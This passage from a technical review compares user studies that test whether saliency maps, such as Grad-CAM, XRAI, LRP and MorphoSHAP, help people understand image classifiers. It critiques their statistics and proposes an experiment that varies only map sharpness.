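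In a third experiment, 32 of the participants rated how well each region depicted its class, from 1 to 10. Their ratings followed the same pattern. XRAI scored 8.6 and Grad-CAM 6.7 on lighthouses and windmills, but XRAI scored 4.5 and Grad-CAM 7.2 on rooms. In the experiment by Kares and colleagues, ratings did not reflect the differences in performance. They probably matched performance here because both tasks depended on how much the region looked like the class.

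How much of the picture was visible may also have affected the ranking. When the researchers gave the same regions to the network that the maps explained, it recognised none of the rooms from 5 per cent of the picture, whatever the source. As they revealed more, XRAI became the best source for rooms. With more than 30 per cent visible, the right class was among the network's five most likely answers about nine times in ten. They did not test people with larger regions, so XRAI's poor result on rooms may apply only to very small regions.

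### Revealing the picture step by step

Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, had people name objects in photographs that appeared gradually, with a new part visible every four seconds, starting with the highest-ranked pixels. Participants had one minute to type the right answer from 17 classes and could try more than once. The 76 people who registered completed 3,836 rounds on 102 photographs.

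The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a sliding window that hid 32-pixel squares, and ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by comparing its parts with learned examples. The researchers compared these with maps from an online game in which people had marked the parts that helped them recognise an object.

| Source of the map | Objects recognised | Average pixels revealed |
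|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 |
| LRP | 84% | 3,332 |
| People | 81% | 3,007 |
| Sliding window | 75% | 3,146 |

ProtoPNet's lead is hard to interpret because its maps could reveal up to a sixth of every picture, while the limits for the other methods were usually lower. LRP and the sliding window had the same limits, so comparing them is a fairer test of a detailed map against a coarse one. People recognised objects 9 percentage points more often with LRP than with the sliding window. But among the three methods that explained a network, the sliding window needed the fewest pixels on 50 of the 102 photographs, compared with 35 for LRP and 17 for ProtoPNet. The sliding window seems to have failed more often than LRP but needed fewer pixels when it worked. The version of LRP tested also spread scores evenly at the bottom of the network, which can reduce resolution.

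The networks' maps often highlighted very different regions from the human maps. LRP maps had only a weak rank correlation with the human ones, and sliding window and ProtoPNet maps often had none. People could still name most of the objects, so many different parts of a photograph can be enough for recognition.

### Regions that follow the shapes in a picture

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) compared several methods in *MorphoSHAP*, revealing the same area of the image for each. Their own method scores shapes instead of pixels or squares. At each brightness level, it finds connected areas darker or brighter than that level and fills any holes in them. A small shape can lie inside a larger one, such as an eye inside a face.

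MorphoSHAP then estimates each shape's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much one player contributes to a team's result. The method replaces hidden shapes with grey and records the class score $v(S)$ when only the set of shapes $S$ is visible. For $M$ shapes, the value of shape $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\Big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big),$$

where the sum covers every set that does not contain $i$. This is the average change in the score from revealing shape $i$, over all the orders in which the shapes could appear. Suppose a picture has two shapes, a clock face and a tower. The score for "clock" is 0.2 with neither visible, 0.6 with only the face, 0.3 with only the tower and 0.9 with both. Revealing the face adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. The tower adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its value is 0.2. The two values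 add up to the total rise of 0.7.

The method also labels each shape by size and geometry, for example as a large elongated structure. The label gives users some information about what the network responded to as well as where, but it describes the shape's outline, and the network may have responded to its colour or texture.

Each of the 43 participants in the user study saw 20 ImageNet photographs, each hidden except for one region and shown next to the heatmap that region came from. They chose the object from four classes or answered "not sure". The visible region was the most important shape for MorphoSHAP and the highest-ranked pixels, up to the same total area, for the other methods.

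| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% |

ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP also estimate Shapley values, but for regions from other ways of dividing up the picture. Prabhakaran and colleagues found a significant difference in accuracy between the methods and conclude that MorphoSHAP significantly improves recognition. But their test shows only that the four methods were not all equal, and Grad-CAM had the highest accuracy. With fewer than 250 trials per method, its lead of 2 points over MorphoSHAP could easily be due to chance. The paper also says that MorphoSHAP put the least mental load on users because its median response time was the shortest, at 6.78 seconds, but the differences in time were not significant. (The number of trials is unclear too. The paper reports 976, but 43 people with 20 photographs each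 would give 860.)

Preferences were much less even. After learning the right answer, participants saw the whole photograph with all four heatmaps and picked the one or two that explained it most clearly and accurately. MorphoSHAP got 60.1 per cent, ShapBPT 24.6 and Grad-CAM 15.2. These figures total 99.9, which leaves almost nothing for PartitionSHAP, and the paper doesn't explain why. Participants were also told to avoid highlights too broad to be informative, which probably counted against Grad-CAM's soft patches. Even so, people clearly preferred the maps with crisp shapes, although they recognised the objects at least as often from Grad-CAM's regions.

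The automatic scores also favoured MorphoSHAP. On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, its insertion score was 0.876, compared with 0.685 for Grad-CAM. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.126, compared with 0.253 for Grad-CAM. People recognised objects about equally well with the two methods, which neither these scores nor the preferences would have predicted.

### Seven maps of the same painting

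Art historians increasingly search image collections with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. A saliency map for CLIP shows which parts of a painting raise that score for a phrase such as "snake". In Schneider (2026), *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, 33 people recruited at two German universities looked at seven paintings, with two phrases for each. For each phrase, they marked the region they thought it referred to, then ranked seven maps by how well the maps matched that region.

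CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM had the best average ranks, while Grad-CAM and two of its variants, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, were near the bottom. A separate test on paintings with boxes around objects gave similar results. In one collection, CLIP Surgery's best boxes overlapped the correct box by at least 30 per cent in 52 per cent of cases, and Grad-CAM's in 27 per cent. This agreement is unsurprising because both tests measure how well a map fits an object.

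How much people agreed depended on the phrase. Schneider measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if there is no agreement. W was 0.83 for the flowers in a painting by Monet, 0.71 for a snake and 0.62 for a left foot. It was low for "lustful", and adding detail to a map can't make it match everyone's idea of which parts of a picture are lustful when those ideas differ.

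People's markings were not always right either. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, participants often marked other mourning women as the Virgin Mary. A map that correctly highlighted only Mary would have matched their markings less well than one that repeated the mistake.

Like the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the study did not isolate the effect of resolution. LayerCAM can add detail from earlier layers, but here it used the same late layer as Grad-CAM, so its low rank is weak evidence about finer maps. The study applied LeGrad to a different version of CLIP from the one used for the other six methods, which may have affected its rank. CLIP Surgery changes how the network processes the picture, partly to remove noise from the map. The map may be easier to read, but it describes an altered calculation. Schneider warns that a legible map can be deceptive because it may not make the model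 more transparent.

A diffuse map may be more faithful than a sharp one. For the word "thief" in a crucifixion scene by Antonello da Messina, two methods weakly highlighted both thieves, while LeGrad highlighted only the feet of one. Schneider suggests that CLIP may never have learned a stable visual concept of a thief that applies to such paintings. If so, a crisp outline around both men would look better but mislead users about what the model has learned.

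### Recognising the object without understanding the model

Prabhakaran and colleagues call their naming task forward simulation, but participants had to name the object regardless of what the network had predicted. People can do this well without learning anything about the network's mistakes.

People can score higher on a recognition test with a map that hides a network's shortcut. If a network recognised lighthouses by the sea around them, a faithful map would reveal only waves, and people would recognise the lighthouse less often than with a map that wrongly revealed the tower.

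The regions that people drew in the experiment by Müller and colleagues illustrate this problem. They contained no information about the network, yet for lighthouses and windmills people recognised them faster than the regions from either saliency method and at least as accurately. The network also did best with the drawn regions, with the right class among its top five answers for 80 per cent of these pictures, compared with 50 per cent for XRAI and 30 per cent for Grad-CAM. A region can therefore help both people and the network recognise an object without showing what the network relied on when it saw the whole picture.

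Hiding most of the picture also removes context that ordinary users have. Someone with the full photograph can see that a dark square is a computer screen, so a region that is hard to recognise by itself may still be informative to them. Müller and colleagues had no group without maps, because people would have found the full picture easier than any of the regions. They acknowledge that their study can't show whether saliency maps are useful.

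Showing only the highest-ranked pixels can also hide from developers that a network relies on an irrelevant feature of its training pictures. Dawoud and colleagues warn that a limit of 10 to 15 per cent may do this. For example, if a network relied on both a horse and a photographer's watermark, and the watermark ranked just below the cut-off, participants would see a recognisable piece of horse but not the watermark.

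Researchers could turn these experiments into tests of understanding by including pictures that the network gets wrong and asking people to name the network's answer. People who could only recognise the object would then fail on all of those pictures.

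## What the user studies have in common and where they differ

Müller's review of 68 user studies, from 52 publications published between 2016 and 2024, is the broadest attempt to find a pattern in these experiments. It includes only studies that used real saliency maps of a real network on pictures, not text or charts, and that measured how people performed rather than only collecting ratings. Each study also had to compare the maps against something else.

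The review set no minimum standard of quality, and only 36 of its 68 studies reported any statistical tests. The review left out several studies in which people searched a picture for a target, because the people who saw maps also got the network's advice, while the others got neither. It therefore provides little evidence about the kind of task in which maps seem most likely to help, since older research on visual inspection consistently found that correct highlights help people find things.

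### How often maps helped, and with which predictions

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared performance with and without maps. Maps helped in 26 of them, made no difference in 33 and made performance worse in 14. The counts add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. Müller warns against reading much into the counts, since they treat strong and weak effects equally.

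The type of task mattered more. People predicted or judged the network in 37 AI-focused studies, interpreted the picture in 27 image-focused studies, and did both in 4 mixed studies. The review's table of individual studies counts as follows when mixed studies are grouped with the AI-focused ones. Among studies with a no-map comparison, about two-thirds of the AI-focused studies show some benefit, compared with only about a third of the image-focused studies.

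Saliency maps helped most consistently when people looked for bugs and biases, such as a classifier's reliance on snow to identify wolves. In two later studies led by Adebayo, people who saw maps were less likely to recommend a biased classifier for sale, but they did not reject it outright. The maps also helped only when the classifier had learned a misleading cue. When the fault was wrong training labels or reset weights, people tended to ignore the maps and go by the predicted labels.

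In image-focused tasks, saliency maps rarely helped people classify pictures, whether the pictures were easy or hard. The exception was in learning, where people who saw maps as feedback while studying similar categories, such as butterfly species, classified new examples better afterwards.

The maps usually helped in AI-focused tasks when the network was wrong, but in image-focused tasks they helped only when it was right. This makes sense because someone checking a network needs to notice that it has used the wrong part of the picture, whereas a doctor needs to be shown the right part. There were exceptions, such as the confused foxes, where the maps looked much the same for right and wrong answers.

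A doctor cannot know in advance which of the network's predictions are right, so the overall benefit depends on how often the network is right. The same was true in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which people judged labels.

### Why method, quality and display seemed to matter little

Müller calls the influence of the explanations themselves surprisingly small, although the explanation method made some difference in 36 studies. Those 36 include comparisons with other types of explanation, and most studies compared methods, so they had a chance to find a difference. Of the 38 studies with more than one version of a saliency map, 18 found a difference between versions, 9 found none and 11 did not compare them.

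The choice of method had most effect when people had to recognise a picture from its highlighted part alone. Real users rarely face that task. Elsewhere, the results were mixed:

- In a study by Achtibat and colleagues, Grad-CAM helped people tell whether a network had relied on an artefact in its data, while people with integrated gradients did no better than guessing.
- In a study of chess, one type of map helped experienced players choose a move. Two others made them play worse, because they highlighted too few or too many positions.
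- Four studies, including the one by Nguyen and colleagues, found no difference between methods.

The quality of the maps often made little difference. People who guessed ages from photographs of faces did equally well with normal and distorted maps. In another experiment, well-placed maps made people more willing to accept the network's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Quality did matter in a study of questions about pictures, where maps that people rated highly helped and maps they rated poorly did harm.

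Müller argues that a saliency map's quality can't matter if the task doesn't depend on knowing where to look. People guessing someone's age already look at the face, and the hard part is estimating the age from the wrinkles. A separate experiment on factory inspection supports this. People looked for faults with the help of simulated highlights, and they did worse with misplaced highlights than with none.

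The small influence may therefore reflect the tasks researchers chose more than the saliency maps themselves. Many of the studies were also too small to rule out a modest difference between methods. The review included only two studies of how maps are displayed. One found no difference between heatmaps and blurring, and the other compared finer and coarser maps.

### Finer and coarser maps of spinal X-rays

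Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-based XAI*, asked 16 spine surgeons and radiologists whether each of 18 X-rays showed a fractured vertebra. With every X-ray, the physicians saw advice from a ResNeXt-50 network and a Grad-CAM map. For nine X-rays, the map came from the network's last convolutional layer. For the other nine, it came from an earlier layer, whose grid has twice as many cells in each direction.

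| Cases or physicians | Accuracy with finer maps minus accuracy with coarser maps | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All | +4.1 points | 0.044 |
| Network reported a fracture | +13.4 | 0.001 |
| Network reported no fracture | −5.9 | 0.073 |
| Easier cases | +7.0 | 0.004 |
| Harder cases | −1.9 | 0.672 |
| More experienced physicians | +6.9 | 0.037 |
| Less experienced physicians | +1.3 | 0.672 |

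This is the closest any of the experiments comes to testing sharpness, and the result favours the finer maps. But the overall difference is about a third of an X-ray per physician, and the two kinds of map appeared on different X-rays. Famiglini and colleagues argue that the two sets were equally hard because the physicians' ratings of difficulty did not differ significantly (p = 0.175). The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the sets were equally hard, and a single unusually easy X-ray could account for the whole difference between the maps.

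The p-values are probably also too small, because the analysis resampled the 16 physicians' scores into samples of 100. Some of the reported intervals are clearly wrong. For the easier cases, the 95 per cent interval is 9.1 to 9.2 points, but the observed difference was 7.0.

Changing the layer also changed what the map highlighted. In one rare type of fracture, the finer map marked a telltale bend at the front of the vertebra, while the coarser map mainly marked a bony projection at the back that the fracture did not involve. Physicians may have done better because the finer map marked the right place, and a blurred version of it might have worked just as well.

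The results for X-rays on which the network reported no fracture resemble those for healthy retinas, where maps lowered doctors' accuracy. More precise highlights on a normal spine may look more like evidence of a fracture, but this is speculative because each group had only a handful of X-rays.

### How accurate a highlight has to be

Baer and colleagues did the reverse, moving the highlight while keeping its look constant. Each chart showed a randomly wandering line 200 time points long, with a peak added for one class or a valley for the other. The peak or valley spanned 30 points. In the most accurate condition, the heatmap covered exactly that stretch, apart from some added noise. In the others, the researchers shifted it to one side, so it missed part of the stretch and covered some of the irrelevant line beside it.

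Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent. After the test, participants also described the pattern they thought the simulated classifier used.

| Overlap with the true region | Average accuracy | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The averages don't show that people's scores were split. With perfect highlights, 23 of the 51 people got at least 80 per cent right, while many of the others stayed near 50 per cent. With 70 or 55 per cent overlap, nobody scored above 75 per cent. Shifting the highlight seems to have reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

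Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent, below which further errors make no difference. But participants' accuracy at 70 per cent was already so close to guessing that it could hardly fall further. In an easier task, the drop from 70 to 55 per cent might have mattered. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the poor heatmaps were useless or misleading.

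It is probably also true of images that a misplaced highlight can stop people from learning what a model does, and that a correct one doesn't guarantee they will. The percentages don't apply to images, though. People can recognise the animal in a photograph and guess what matters even if the highlight is slightly off, so they may tolerate larger errors. They may also be slower to notice that a classifier relies on something unexpected, because a familiar object already suggests an explanation.

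Low overlap may also do less harm when blur makes the highlight too large than when a shift puts it in the wrong place. A feature 16 pixels wide inside a 32-pixel Grad-CAM cell fills only a quarter of the highlighted area, but all of it is there for the viewer to search for, whereas the shifted heatmaps cut off part of the peak.

### "Why this class?" and "why this and not that?"

People may also do badly with a faithful map because it was computed for a different question from theirs. The framework by Elisha and colleagues distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and questions about one class from questions about a group of classes, such as "Why dog?".

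The standard methods in these experiments produce maps for "Why husky?". To adapt Grad-CAM to a comparison between classes $A$ and $B$, Elisha and colleagues take the gradient of the difference between the two class scores and keep the negative values. The map is then

$$M^{A,B}=\sum_k\big(\alpha^A_k-\alpha^B_k\big)A^k,$$

which is the map for $A$ minus the map for $B$, both before ReLU removes the negative values. Suppose the fur scores 3 for both breeds, while the ears score 2 for "husky" and −1 for "shih-tzu". The ordinary husky map highlights the fur most strongly. In the comparison, the fur scores 0 and the ears score 3.

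This distinction helps explain some of the disappointing results, such as those for the two kinds of fox. An ordinary map may mostly show features that both kinds share. A comparison map could remove this shared evidence, but it would still show only where the remaining evidence is.

In this framework, "fine-grained" refers to how narrow the classes are, not to pixel resolution. "Why husky?" is a fine-grained question and "Why dog?" is a coarse-grained one, but the same 7 by 7 grid can serve for both. Elisha and colleagues even describe integrated gradients maps as coarse, because their highlights are scattered, although the method scores every pixel separately.

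The researchers tested the framework with automatic scores only, so this work does not show whether comparison maps help people. One score measures how the gap between two classes' probabilities changes when the pixels that supposedly favour one class over the other are blacked out. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 22.64 and integrated gradients, which produces finer maps, scored 13.48, so finer resolution did not make a map better at separating classes. IIA, a method that combines gradients from several layers, scored best at 25.07. Three of the four researchers had also helped to develop IIA.

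### The main experiments side by side

The table gives the main results for tasks with a measurable outcome. "None" means that people saw no map.

| Experiment | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues, huskies | Predict a classifier that relies on the background | Correct predictions | Grad-CAM 82.5%, SmoothGrad 74.0%, plain gradient 65.6%, none 61.6% |
| Colin and colleagues, leaves | Predict a classifier that seems to rely on veins and edges | Correct predictions | SmoothGrad 85.0%, plain gradient 84.8%, Grad-CAM 82.6%, none 75.2% |
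| Colin and colleagues, foxes | Predict a classifier that confuses two species | Correct predictions | Plain gradient 60.0%, none 59.9%, SmoothGrad 55.6%, Grad-CAM 53.7% |
| Kares and colleagues | Estimate how often a network is right | Average error | Grad-CAM 18.1 points, guided backpropagation 20.3, LIME 21.3 |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Predict whether a network detects an animal | Correct predictions | LRP 60.7%, none 55.1% |
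| *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* | Tell whether a network used the picture or the caption | Correct answers | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad 52% together (guessing 50%) |
| Im and colleagues | Choose the better of two networks | Correct choices | No significant difference between SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and none |
| Shitole and colleagues | Judge which hidden regions matter more | Correct answers out of 10 | Structured attention graph 8.6, I-GOS 5.4, Grad-CAM 5.3 |
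| Baer and colleagues | Predict a simulated classifier of charts | Correct predictions | 69.0% with perfect highlights, 52.5% with 55% overlap |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Accept or reject labels for objects and dogs | Correct decisions | Objects: Grad-CAM 72.6%, none 72.4%. Dogs: Grad-CAM 60.6%, none 61.7% |
| Sayres and colleagues | Detect diabetic eye disease with a network's grades | Share of diseased eyes detected | Integrated gradients 89%, grades without a map 88% |
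| Famiglini and colleagues | Detect spinal fractures | Correct diagnoses | Finer Grad-CAM 4.1 points ahead of coarser Grad-CAM |
| Selvaraju and colleagues | Name the object from the map alone | Correct answers | Guided Grad-CAM 61.2%, guided backpropagation 44.4% |
| Müller, Thoß and colleagues | Recognise a scene from 5% of the picture | Correct answers | Grad-CAM 88.0%, XRAI 85.6% |
| Dawoud and colleagues | Name an object as the picture appears | Objects recognised | LRP 84%, sliding window 75% |
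| Prabhakaran and colleagues | Name an object from the highlighted region | Correct answers | Grad-CAM 91.7%, MorphoSHAP 89.7% |

### An experiment that would vary only sharpness

None of these experiments changed the sharpness of a map and nothing else. Baer and colleagues suggest using their approach, which sets one property to controlled levels and measures what people can do, to study sparsity. Researchers could use it for resolution too:

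1. Train two classifiers on photographs of animals with a planted cue. One relies on something large, such as the background, and the other on something small, such as a mark on the ear. Swap the cues to confirm that the answers change.
2. Make one pixel-level map for each photograph and check that it covers the cue. Produce coarser versions by averaging the scores over blocks 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide and enlarging the result smoothly.
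3. Colour the pixels by rank, so that every version contains the same amount of each colour. The displayed scores then have the same Gini index, and only their arrangement differs. Lay every version over the same photograph.
4. Assign people at random to one version, to no map, or to fine maps from a copy of the network with random weights.
5. Let people study examples with maps, then ask them to predict the classifier's answers for new photographs without maps. In half of these, the cue should point to the wrong animal, so that simply naming the animal scores 50 per cent.

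Every photograph should appear in all the versions, with different people seeing each version. This avoids the main weakness of the X-ray experiment. The analysis should allow for differences between photographs as well as between people.

Averaging over blocks larger than the cue also reduces the map's overlap with the cue. To separate this effect from that of coarseness, an extra group could see fine maps shifted until they overlap the cue only as much as the coarse maps do. If people did worse with the shifted maps than with the coarse ones, that would confirm that a highlight in the wrong place does more harm than one that is too large.

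The experiment would have to be large. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points. Under the same assumptions, detecting a difference of 4 points takes about 230 people per group, or about 290 if the test allows for a difference in either direction. Most of the experiments in the table had far fewer.

If detail helps by isolating small features, people should do better with fine maps when the cue is the mark on the ear. Colin and colleagues suggest that speckle makes large features harder to recognise, in which case people should do worse with fine maps when the cue is the background.
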